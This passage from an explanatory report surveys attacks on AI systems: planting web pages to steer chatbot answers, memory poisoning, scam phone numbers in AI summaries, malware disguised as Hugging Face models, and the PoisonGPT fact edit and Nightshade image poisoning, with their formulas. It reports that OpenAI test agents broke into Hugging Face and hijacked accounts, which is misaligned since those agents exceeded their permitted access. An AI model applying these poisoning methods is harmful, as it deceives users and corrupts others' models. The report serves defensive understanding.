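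Some criminal cases may have gone unnoticed because, as Kasabji points out, an attack may leave no malware or stolen password to find. Microsoft's search could have caught a criminal's instruction in a link, but it would have missed one hidden in a document or email for the assistant to read, which Microsoft lists as another way of poisoning a memory.

Criminals may also have little use for most assistants' memories at the moment. A note that recommends a website might bring in a customer months later, which is more useful to a business than to a thief. A false note about a supplier's bank details would be worth much more to a thief if the assistant could make payments. Kasabji recommends that a person approve payments, contracts and major system changes, so that no single false memory can cause them.

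### Paying to appear in chatbot answers

In retrieval poisoning, one planted page can influence an assistant's answers to everyone who asks about its subject, without users having to click anything. Marketers call getting chatbots to mention a client "generative engine optimisation" (GEO).

Sellers have a strong commercial incentive to influence chatbots' recommendations. Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results* reports an estimate by Similarweb, a web-traffic company, that chatbots sent people to websites more than 230 million times a month as of September 2025, three times as often as a year earlier. Evan Bailyn, whose firm sells generative engine optimization (GEO), said that AI accounted for an average of 44% of his clients' referrals. Much of GEO is ordinary marketing, such as writing clearer product pages. It becomes data skewing when a seller floods the web with advertisements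 disguised as independent reviews.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, exposed this kind of business on 15 March 2026, in its annual consumer-rights programme. At CCTV's request, an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and used it to promote a smartwatch that didn't exist, the Apollo-9. According to China Media Project (2026), the watch supposedly had "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The insider published AI-written reviews by fictional customers and praise from fictional experts. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several others were too.

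The speed indicates that the chatbots found the articles by searching, because a developer would be very unlikely to train and release a new model in that time. Many accounts still call this training-data poisoning, including OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026). China Media Project attributes such manipulation to hidden instructions, as in Microsoft's cases, but the demonstration it describes relied on fake articles. Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, distinguishes the two stages more carefully. He told Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) that people should first ask whether the problem arose during training or when the model retrieved material to answer a question. He compared planting content to giving the model a doctored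 reference room.

In the staged Apollo-9 test, chatbots included the watch in lists of recommended wristbands even when users didn't ask about it by name, and despite the many real products on the market.

It is harder to know how well the commercial services work. CGTN (2026), the English-language arm of Chinese state television, reported that one provider claimed more than 200 clients in a year and promised them a place among the top three results on almost any AI platform. The provider couldn't keep that promise to four clients selling the same kind of product. According to China Media Project, three-month subscriptions to such services cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan, or about $520 to $4,765. The founder of one company said that businesses all hope their competitors won't poison AI, even though they do it themselves.

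Some providers also offer to damage a client's rivals by feeding AI systems false information about them. Western marketers worry about the same thing. Jordan Parkes, who runs a research company, told Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* that competitors can't really lower a brand's ranking in ChatGPT but "can definitely trash your reputation." His comment describes a risk and doesn't show how often companies do this.

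The trade continued after the exposé, and Beijing Youth Daily found in June that it had become better known. Instead of promising recommendations, sellers had begun offering to improve the "accuracy" with which AI models understand a brand. Many customers were small or new brands that couldn't afford advertising on large platforms, including makers of health products and cosmetics. A seller typically asks a chatbot a set of questions, publishes its material, and then asks the questions again. If the chatbot now mentions the client, the seller considers the job done. The comparison provides some evidence that the material worked, but the seller chooses the questions, and chatbots often give different answers to the same question even without new material.

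In January 2026, before the broadcast, China's State Administration for Market Regulation had already named AI-generated advertising as a major challenge in its priorities for the year. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* interpreted the broadcast as a sign that regulators were watching GEO more closely.

The government also has political reasons to emphasise the threat. China Media Project notes that officials warned about data poisoning and "hostile forces" months before the programme. The Ministry of State Security later accused foreign enemies of using GEO to spread rumours, according to *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* from the Chinese outlet 数据猿. The smartwatch demonstration doesn't support that accusation, because it involved only a commercial technique.

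### The hot-dog test

In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website and presented himself as a champion. By the next day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search results were repeating the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the trick took about 20 minutes. It showed that an attacker may not need special software or dozens of fake reviews.

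Germain had chosen a subject that almost nobody searches for, so his page had no competition. Academics had used the same explanation, a data void, to account for chatbots citing the Pravda network. His test is weak evidence of how easily someone could change an answer about mortgages, where a false page would compete with thousands of others.

Obscure questions are common, though. According to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, Google has said that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before. BGR also describes a study in which Ahrefs, a marketing company, asked ChatGPT for recommendations and found that about 67% of its sources were blogs and online lists. Ahrefs rated a third of these as coming from low-authority sites. Almost 80% of more than 1,000 cited blog posts had been updated the same year. BGR takes this as evidence that ChatGPT favours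 recent pages, but we can't conclude that without knowing how many of the posts it didn't cite were equally recent.

Google later changed its spam policy to mention attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. The company says the change only clarified rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

### Fake customer-service numbers

Criminals have used the same weakness to steal from people. Someone who asks a chatbot for an airline's phone number usually plans to call it right away, so a fraudster who gets his own number into the answer can make money the same day.

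*SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, published by the security company ZeroFox in July 2025, describes one such operation. ZeroFox reports finding dozens of PDF files on a University of Michigan file-sharing drive, all less than a day old and listing false contact details for well-known companies. It found similar files on other university websites and on the site of Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. The fraudsters wrote pages as questions and reposted them on sites such as Goodreads, a book-review site. An AI-generated answer on Google then gave one of the false phone numbers as genuine. ZeroFox got the same result with several other numbers and brands, but it called the methods "classic SEO poisoning" and rated the threat as low.

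Aurascape, another security company, found a similar scheme in December 2025. When its researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, they got the number of a fraudulent call centre. They got the same number when they asked about booking with British Airways. Aurascape believed this was the first real campaign of its kind, although ZeroFox had described very similar methods five months earlier.

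A wrong number doesn't prove that someone planted it. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a test by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, shows how often chatbots get numbers wrong in general. ChatGPT gave a number in 97% of cases, and Perplexity and Google's AI Mode did so in 99%, so they rarely responded that they didn't have one. The two security companies have stronger evidence of planting, because they found planted pages containing the fraudulent numbers. A chatbot is also unlikely to give two unrelated airlines the same wrong number by chance.

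People have lost money to these scams. Android Authority reported that Alex Rivlin, a business owner, looked up customer support for the cruise company Royal Caribbean and got a scammer's number from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) records that victims reported financial losses and unauthorised charges. Investigators can document such losses more easily than they can trace one to a particular planted page. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) reported that the problem was continuing and that the likely cause was numbers planted on obscure websites.

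In this fraud, retrieval poisoning sometimes involves breaking into websites. According to Aurascape, the criminals put their files on compromised government and university websites because AI systems are more likely to trust those sites. But some of the sites may have let anyone upload files, since ZeroFox advised their owners to require a login.

### Fake downloads

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described criminals who used planted websites to break into computers. Since March the company had identified more than 150 domains that it believed were serving malware disguised as free programs, such as CrystalDiskInfo and HWMonitor. These programs appeal to people with powerful graphics cards, which are useful for mining cryptocurrency.

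Victims who downloaded one of the programs got a working copy and a malicious file. When they opened the program, the file silently installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate tool for controlling computers remotely. The criminals used it to install mining software, and Microsoft warned that they could later use the same access to steal data or install ransomware.

Chatbots' role is less certain. Microsoft first says that the sites were appearing in chatbot conversations as well as search results, but later says only that users "may have been directed" to them by chatbots. It bases this on reports from April 2026 and on VirusTotal records that mention chatbot traffic, and it shows one chatbot answer with links to the malicious sites. It doesn't estimate how many victims came from chatbots.

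The criminals designed the sites to rank highly in ordinary searches, and may not have been targeting chatbots. A chatbot that searches the web would find the same pages. Either way, the criminals planted the sites to get into computers, so the campaign is an example of data skewing helping conventional intrusion.

### Marketing or crime

The people behind the fake support lines and the malicious downloads are clearly threat actors. The 31 companies in Microsoft's memory study are marketers, even though they hid instructions from the people who clicked their buttons. Germain and the insider who invented the Apollo-9 were testing the systems to expose a weakness.

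The Chinese GEO providers are harder to classify. A company that pays for fake reviews deceives customers mainly to sell something, while one that pays to spread false information about a competitor is deliberately attacking that competitor, much like the app-store raters and the buyers of fake complaints in Bursztein's account. CCTV showed that such services were on sale, but not how many companies had bought them.

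Counting all of these cases as attacks would make the growth of AI marketing look like a change in criminal tactics. The confirmed criminal cases are fewer and involve fraudsters and malware distributors who were manipulating search results before chatbots began to repeat those results.

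## Malicious models on public repositories

Criminals have also disguised malware as AI models. Many developers build on models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets. Security companies reported malicious uploads there in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and some accounts use the word "poisoning". SecuriTricks' *Poisoning the well* (2026), for example, summarises a report on repositories that hosted malware disguised as legitimate applications. But these uploads attacked the computers of people who downloaded them, and the companies that found them don't report that any model's answers had changed.

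### How a model file can run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a Python tool that can store almost any kind of object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and the computer follows them when it loads the file. Some instructions call functions, so an attacker can add one that starts his own program as soon as someone loads the model, as the software company JFrog explains in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. A trained model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers, and a file containing only numbers can't start a program this way.

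In that title, "backdoor" means remote access to a computer, not a behaviour a model learned in training. The phrase "backdoored model" in a headline could mean either.

Suppose the travel site from the earlier example builds its assistant on a free model that the hotelier has uploaded. He might have added code to the file that sends him the site's passwords when an engineer loads it. The assistant's recommendations may still be unbiased, because he hasn't changed the model's parameters. Or he might have trained the model to favour his hotel. That file would be safe to load, but the assistant would give biased recommendations.

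The first version is a conventional intrusion delivered through a model file, and the site has to clean its computers and change its passwords afterward. The second is data poisoning. The hotelier carried it out on his own computer before sharing the resulting model, which the site then has to replace.

The defences differ as well. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, though in 2024 it only marked suspicious pickle files as unsafe and still let people download them. It also developed safetensors, a safer format for storing a model's data. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a way to compromise even that format. Safetensors also protects only against hidden code, so the hotelier's biased model could be stored in a safetensors file like any other model.

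### JFrog's hundred models

In early 2024, JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. It said the count excluded false positives and covered only models with "real, harmful payloads". But the same report later said that most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bug-bounty hunters, who look for security flaws for rewards. One of its examples only opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's own team had uploaded another to show that code could get past Hugging Face's scanner.

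l33tdawg (2024), in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, relays an Ars Technica article that also describes most of the hundred as apparently harmless tests. In an email to Ars Technica, JFrog singled out ten of the models. Ten is therefore a better starting point than 100 for anyone counting attacks, and even some of the more alarming uploads may have been experiments.

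JFrog's main example was a model uploaded by a new user called baller423. Loading the model opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets someone at the other end run commands on it. The connection went to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network, which suggests that a researcher was responsible. A second account, star23, uploaded a model with the same code but a different address, in a data centre. The model's page carried a warning not to download it.

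These clues are not conclusive, since a criminal could have routed the connection through a university's computer. JFrog set up an isolated machine with fake secrets and let it connect to the attacker's server. Nobody sent any commands, and the connection ended after a day. Either a researcher who only wanted to prove that the code worked or a criminal who recognised the trap might have behaved this way.

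Users had also complained about another of star23's models. JFrog inferred from the complaints that these users were victims, but it didn't report any loss of data or money, or any change in how the models answered questions. JFrog has good evidence that people could use Hugging Face to deliver malicious code, but much weaker evidence that criminals were doing so in large numbers. It sells a product that screens downloaded models, so it had a commercial reason to prefer a higher estimate.

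### Two broken files in 2025

In January 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, told Hugging Face about two more models with reverse shells. Hugging Face's scanner hadn't flagged either. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual format, and the pickle data inside broke off soon after the malicious code.

To find out why the damage mattered, ReversingLabs made two harmless pickle files that differed by a single byte, one valid and one broken near the end. Both contained code that created a small text file. Hugging Face's scanner warned about the valid file, but for the broken one it reported an error and did not flag the code as dangerous. Python ran the code in both files. It follows a pickle file's instructions one at a time, so it had already created the text file when it reached the error in the broken one.

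Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed its scanner to handle broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a proof of concept than a criminal campaign. PyTorch, the software they were supposedly made for, couldn't load them with its standard function because of their unusual compression, so anyone who tried to use them in the ordinary way would probably have got an error message and avoided infection.

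One of the two repositories was called ballr7, and star23's uploads had included baller8 and baller13. The same person may have been testing Hugging Face's defences a year later, although ReversingLabs doesn't suggest this and anyone could have borrowed the name from JFrog's report.

The stored object was broken, so there was no working model whose behaviour the attacker could have altered. *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks on software suppliers, classifies the case as an abuse of trust in the models on Hugging Face, which is more accurate than calling it poisoning.

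### The fake OpenAI release of May 2026

*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes a case with much less doubt about criminal intent. On 7 May, HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its creator had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

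On Windows, the script downloaded an infostealer, a program that searches a computer for valuable data and sends it to the attacker. This one collected saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed silently. Because the malicious code was in the script, using a safe format for the model's parameters would not have protected the user.

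The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The attackers had used fake approval to skew the site's popularity ranking and lead people to the malware.

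The 244,000 figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because even a real person who downloaded the repository was safe unless they ran the script on Windows. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many people ran it. It advises anyone who did to wipe the computer and replace every password and access key stored on it, which is the remedy for an intrusion. It doesn't report any tampering with the model's parameters.

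HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with almost the same malicious script. They had appeared on 24 April under names that referred to popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. An internet domain used in the attack had also served malware that communicated with a server known from an earlier campaign on npm, a library of JavaScript software. In that campaign, the attackers had given a malicious package nearly the same name as a real one. HiddenLayer thinks the campaigns may be linked. If they are, the same criminals took a method that had worked on software developers and tried it on people who download AI models, again to steal passwords.

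### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin showed in *PoisonGPT* how an attacker could publish a model that is safe to load but gives false answers. They altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

They used a technique called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes a single fact without retraining the model. A language model contains many matrices, grids of parameters that turn one list of numbers into another. Suppose that W is one of these matrices, k is the list of numbers that represents "first man who landed on the moon", and v is the output that would lead the model to answer "Yuri Gagarin". In a simplified version of the method, the edited matrix is

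W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the question now leads to the false answer. For any input x at right angles to k, kᵀx is zero, so W′x equals Wx and the model treats that input as before. Inputs on related subjects are rarely exactly at right angles to k, so their results can change a little. ROME's full formula reduces these side effects by accounting for the inputs the matrix usually receives.

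Huynh and Hardouin tested the original and the edited model on the ToxiGen benchmark and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. ToxiGen tests how well a model recognises hateful statements, so an edit to what the model says about the moon landing would hardly affect the score. The result shows that the edit did little damage elsewhere, but not that other benchmarks would miss it. A history quiz that asked about the moon landing would have caught the edit, but a tester who doesn't know which fact an attacker has changed can't ask about every fact.

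They also argue that users have no reliable way to trace a model back to its training data. Even if the developers publish everything, differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to retrain the model and get identical parameters. This difficulty is real, although their company, Mithril Security, had a commercial interest in raising it because it was about to launch a product to certify where models came from.

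Huynh and Hardouin made PoisonGPT by changing a model's parameters directly, without touching any training data, so strictly speaking it isn't data poisoning. It would count under Hershkovitz's broader definition, which includes tampering with pre-trained models. Either way, it was a demonstration. On its Hugging Face page, they warned visitors that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, although they didn't mention the false fact. A press report in the AI Incident Database includes that warning, but a careless reader of the database could easily count PoisonGPT as an attack. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two had publicly admitted what they had done, so we can't tell from this case whether the site would have found the edit on its own.

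### What a code scanner can't find

PoisonGPT is the only one of these cases known to involve a change to what a model told its users, and researchers made that change. JFrog, ReversingLabs and HiddenLayer all found malicious code, but none of them reported a model that a criminal or a government had trained to misbehave and then published.

However, these companies' scans were unlikely to find a poisoned model. JFrog's scanner checked model files for code that would run on loading, and ReversingLabs' product checked for code that could start programs or open network connections. A model with a trained backdoor contains no such code, so the scans would give much the same results whether public repositories held no poisoned models or several dozen.

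Malicious code also benefits an attacker sooner. The maker of a poisoned model has to persuade people to choose it over better-known ones and let it do something valuable, such as write software or make payments. This could change as developers give AI agents more freedom to run commands. In an attack like the one Hu and colleagues tested, the poisoning would come before the intrusion.

### Stolen access as a route to poisoning

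Attackers can also start by stealing access to an existing repository. Anyone with permission to change its files can add malicious code to a model, replace the model's parameters with altered ones, or edit a dataset that other people train on. Developers who download from the repository then get the attacker's version under a name they already trust.

Such permissions have leaked before. Software often logs in to Hugging Face with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that in 2024 an outsider may have obtained tokens and other secrets from Spaces, where users host demonstration apps. Some months earlier, Lasso Security had found more than 1,600 Hugging Face tokens exposed on Hugging Face and GitHub, a software-sharing site. Researchers at Wiz, another security company, showed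 that attackers could use a malicious model against other customers of the same service and potentially compromise their models. In that attack, a model file that runs code would be the first step towards poisoning somebody else's model.

Some attackers may be able to gain access by impersonating a company, without stealing anything. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a copy of a case from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, describes a researcher who registered an account in a company's name. Employees found the account, assumed it was official and joined it. The next step in the case was access to AI models.

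The fake OpenAI release could have led to poisoning in a similar way. People who download models from Hugging Face are often developers, and some can edit their employers' models and datasets. An attacker who stole their passwords and login sessions could have edited those models and datasets too. HiddenLayer doesn't report that anyone did, and the emphasis on cryptocurrency wallets suggests the thieves wanted money quickly.

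In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test carried out the most serious break-in at Hugging Face so far. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises the company's longer report of 27 July, the agents had obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its source code or to the software it distributes. On the published evidence, the intrusion could have become a poisoning attack but did not.

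That conclusion is limited because Hugging Face's statement of 16 July covers only public models and datasets, and the company made it while the investigation was still under way. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked two users' accounts in May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed that activity said the agents seemed to be testing the site's network. They found no evidence that the agents had got in.

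A thief who did replace a popular model's parameters would avoid most of the obstacles to planting text on the web, because he would be changing the finished product. His main risk is that Hugging Face records every change to a repository. The owner can see that a file is different and restore the old one, and careful users can refuse any version they haven't tested. But the record shows only that billions of numbers have changed, as they would in a genuine update. If the change came from the account of an employee who normally makes such updates, his colleagues might have no reason to question it.

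## Sabotage by insiders and poisoning as protest

An employee who works on an AI model can use their own access to interfere with it. Some outsiders also try to corrupt models, mainly in protest rather than for profit or propaganda. They include artists who object to AI companies training on their pictures, and activists who want to stop AI development.

### The intern at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with model training. The story spread on Chinese social media that October. Some posts described virus-like code planted in the company's training system and put the damage at up to $10 million, according to Fortune (2024). ByteDance confirmed the malicious interference but said that claims of 8,000 affected processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated, according to TechNode (2024).

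ByteDance accused Tian of tampering with code rather than data, though Chinese media often call this a poisoning case. UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* describes an internal notice from November 2024. The notice said he had written and altered code to attack a research project's training because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The company said its products and main AI models weren't affected.

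Tian gave his own version in a podcast on 12 October 2026. The same day, former colleagues published a long technical report that contradicts him.

| | When it happened | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's notice | June and July 2024 | Wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training |
| Tian | About five times in roughly ten days | Used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs |
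| Former colleagues | March to 30 July 2024 | Tampered with the code behind at least two projects |

DoNews' *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026) reports that Tian denies any of this was poisoning. In Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), his former colleagues say his directory contained scripts that imitated hardware faults and avoided monitoring. Such scripts would be harder to detect than a stopped job, which a researcher soon notices and can restart, and a team could have spent weeks looking for a fault in its machines because of them.

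ByteDance's dates don't match either account. UDN relays 2024 reports that training results swung up and down while engineers failed to find the cause. This is closer to the colleagues' version, although the reports may have come from the same colleagues. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) found that two of the three named witnesses were joint first authors on Goku, a video generator that was one of the affected projects. So the document probably comes from people who were there, but it is still one side's account. Tian had not publicly answered it by mid-October.

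The two sides also disagree about his motive. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* (2026), Tian told Bloomberg that he shut down a colleague's program to free computing power for other researchers. Huxiu objects that a corrupted training run frees no computing power because its processors stay busy with useless work. This objection depends on how sound the colleagues' technical evidence is.

ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), which Insurance Journal (2024) called an unusually large claim against an intern. The company also demanded a public apology, according to TechNode. The court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of the claim, and to forfeit all his wages. ByteDance's appeal is still pending, according to ifeng.

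### Deleted data and dishonest labels

In another Chinese case, an engineer destroyed training data outright. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that the engineer, surnamed Wang, logged in to a group of servers that his department had been told to stop using and ran a command to delete another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it, erasing 89 terabytes, including training material and models the company had developed itself.

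Wang claimed he thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an outside acquaintance use the company's computers and was making room for that person's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. Prosecutors called the case Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. Wang misused an old login to delete files, which is much closer to conventional intrusion than to poisoning, and missing files are easier to notice than false ones.

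Data labellers are better placed than either man to poison data in the strict sense. Developers pay them to label examples, for instance by marking reviews as fake or genuine, and the model learns from their answers. Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment with mislabelled security alerts is a laboratory version of what a dishonest labeller could do.

Developers can reduce the risk by having several people label each example. Suppose the hotelier bribes one of the travel site's labellers to pass his fake reviews as genuine. If the site uses one labeller per review, every fake that reaches his accomplice gets the wrong label. If three people label each review and the majority decides, he also needs at least one of the two honest labellers to make a mistake. If each of them independently misjudges 10% of his fakes, this happens 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the time. Three honest labellers would get only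 2.8% wrong, so the bribe still helps him a lot. The site may also find it hard to tell his accomplice from a careless labeller.

### How Nightshade teaches a false association

Artists lack an insider's access to a developer's data, but they control the pictures they publish. In 2023 a team at the University of Chicago built Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns something false. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents the tool as a way for artists and companies to deter AI developers who ignore requests not to use their work.

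An image generator learns from pictures with captions. The simplest attack would be to publish pictures of cats captioned "dog", but an automated check could easily find the mismatch. Nightshade starts with a real picture of a dog and a correct caption. It then has a generator produce a typical cat, and changes the dog picture slightly until a model represents it in nearly the same way as the cat. If x is the dog picture, a the generated cat and δ the alteration, the tool searches for the δ that minimises

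D(F(x + δ), F(a))

while keeping the visible change below a limit. F turns a picture into the list of numbers that the model works with, and D measures the distance between two such lists. A person still sees a dog with an accurate caption. The model learns to associate the word "dog" with features of a cat.

The team tested this on one model it trained from scratch and three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, that it updated with new pictures. About 50 altered pictures made the attack succeed 70–80% of the time, and 200 raised the rate above 84%. The simple method of swapping captions needed 500 to 1,000 pictures. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky".

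These numbers are low because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. But the number of altered pictures an attacker needs increases with the amount of clean data, unlike the number of documents in the text experiments, which stayed nearly constant. Shan and colleagues found that poisoning the model trained from scratch took about 2% as many altered pictures as there were clean pictures related to the target. LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, has about 282,000 related to "fantasy" and 19.7 million related to "portrait". If the 2% held at that scale, an attacker would need about 5,600 altered pictures for "fantasy" and almost 400,000 for "portrait".

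Poisoning the existing models took far fewer pictures because the team updated them with only 100,000 clean ones. Shan and colleagues put "dog" at 0.1% of training pictures, so an update that size would contain about 100 clean pictures of dogs, and an attacker might add at least as many poisoned ones. A model updated with tens of millions of new pictures would probably be much harder to poison.

The researchers also tried to wreck a whole model. When they poisoned 250 different concepts with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL did worse on standard measures than an image generator from 2017. The 25,000 altered pictures, used alongside 100,000 clean ones, made up 20% of the total, the same share that earlier attacks of this general kind had needed.

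### What later researchers did to the altered pictures

Shan and colleagues tested several defences, such as discarding pictures that didn't seem to match their captions and having software rewrite every caption. None reduced the attack's success rate by more than 6 percentage points. They also argued that Nightshade would be useful even if a developer learned to detect it, because the developer would then leave the artist's pictures out of the training data, as the artist wanted.

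*LightShed*, presented at a security conference in 2025, undermines that argument. Its developers ran the public protection tools on many pictures and trained a model to recognise the alterations. The model detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without wrongly flagging any clean ones. It also estimates the alteration and subtracts it from the picture, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. An AI developer can therefore restore the artist's picture and train on it anyway.

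LightShed's creators say the tools offer "only a false sense of protection", according to TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025). They published their work partly to warn artists, the University of Cambridge says. A new version of Nightshade might evade LightShed for a while, but artists can't recall pictures that other people have already copied, and a developer can keep trying new ways to clean them.

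*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found a similar weakness in Glaze, an earlier tool from the Chicago team. People can copy an artist's style by fine-tuning a model on 10 or 20 of the artist's pictures, and Glaze is meant to prevent this. Adding noise to the protected pictures and enlarging them with another model defeated it, and a later version of Glaze did no better in a test with one artist's work. Marcin Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) cites this study as evidence against both tools, but it is weaker evidence against Nightshade, which doesn't need to protect every picture an artist has published as long as enough altered ones get into a large training set.

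People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release. This shows that many people were interested, but not how many altered pictures they published or whether any reached a commercial model. Shan and colleagues ran their experiments on models they had trained or updated themselves. Wilkowski also doubts that tools designed against Stable Diffusion and similar generators would work on newer systems such as GPT and Gemini.

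### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed corrupted text to the crawlers that collect training data for AI companies. The group says on its website that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems," according to Futurism. Participating owners hide links on their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs.

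A member told the technology site The Register that people in the group work for major American AI companies. Red Hot Cyber, relaying The Register's report, says five people were involved. These claims rest on anonymous sources. Even if they are true, the members used a method available to any website owner, and nothing in these reports suggests that they also sabotaged models at work.

Futurism reported that it wasn't clear how many sites would join or whether AI companies could easily filter the code out, and neither outlet reports that any model got worse. The project's supporters cite Anthropic's finding that a small number of documents can plant a backdoor, but that backdoor depended on a rare trigger. Poison Fountain has no trigger and is meant to make models worse at programming in general, so its effect should depend on its share of all the code a model trains on. The web already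 contains a lot of accidentally faulty code, which makes the planted code harder to spot but also means that AI companies already have a reason to filter out bad code.

Other projects mainly try to waste a crawler's time. Nepenthes leads crawlers through an endless series of meaningless pages, while Iocaine intercepts them and gives them poisoned links. The internet company Cloudflare offers its customers a similar product, AI Labyrinth. According to Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, large publishers such as the Associated Press and Condé Nast have begun using it. These methods can protect a site even if no model learns from the junk, but they can't protect material that someone has copied elsewhere.

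Rambler notes that nobody can prove these methods have a wide effect, because most AI companies rarely comment on them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but this doesn't show that the attempts did any damage.

### A president who died of rabies

A group on Reddit had a more visible result. In June 2026, members posted that President Donald Trump had died of rabies after his vice-president, supposedly aged 205, bit him. For a time, when people asked, the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that Trump was dead, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The answer appears to have been corrected since.

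AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the claim, but this was probably retrieval poisoning, like the BBC journalist's hot-dog article. Unlike that article's subject, though, Trump is one of the most widely covered people in the world, so a lack of other pages about him can't explain the mistake. There may still have been few pages that directly addressed whether he was dead, because reporters don't normally report that a living president is alive.

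The group had 46,000 followers in August, seven months after it started, but AdNews doesn't say how many of them post false stories. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content was clearly satire. This is reasonable for people reading the group's page, where the joke is obvious, but the AI summary repeated the claim without the details that made it absurd. Robbie Ford of Monash University compared the group's methods with those of companies that try to get chatbots to mention their brands.

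### Self-defence or damage to other people

Supporters see poisoning as a response to companies that take people's work without asking. In an article republished by Stuff (2026), academics at Monash University compare it with strikes, workplace sabotage and Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat on a segregated bus. They argue that poisoning could be justified civil disobedience if AI companies violate people's rights with the state's approval. They cite a claim that generative AI threatens Britain's creative industries, which are worth £124.6 billion and provide more than 2.4 million jobs. Shan and colleagues argue more narrowly that artists can ask developers not to use their work, but compliance is voluntary and artists have no reliable way to check it.

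One weakness in the comparison with Parks is that she broke the law openly and was arrested, while Poison Fountain's members are anonymous and their method depends on deceiving crawlers. John Rawls, the philosopher whom the Monash academics quote, thought that civil disobedience had to be public and that those who engaged in it should accept the legal consequences. Poison Fountain's actions are more like covert sabotage than what Rawls had in mind, though that doesn't make them wrong.

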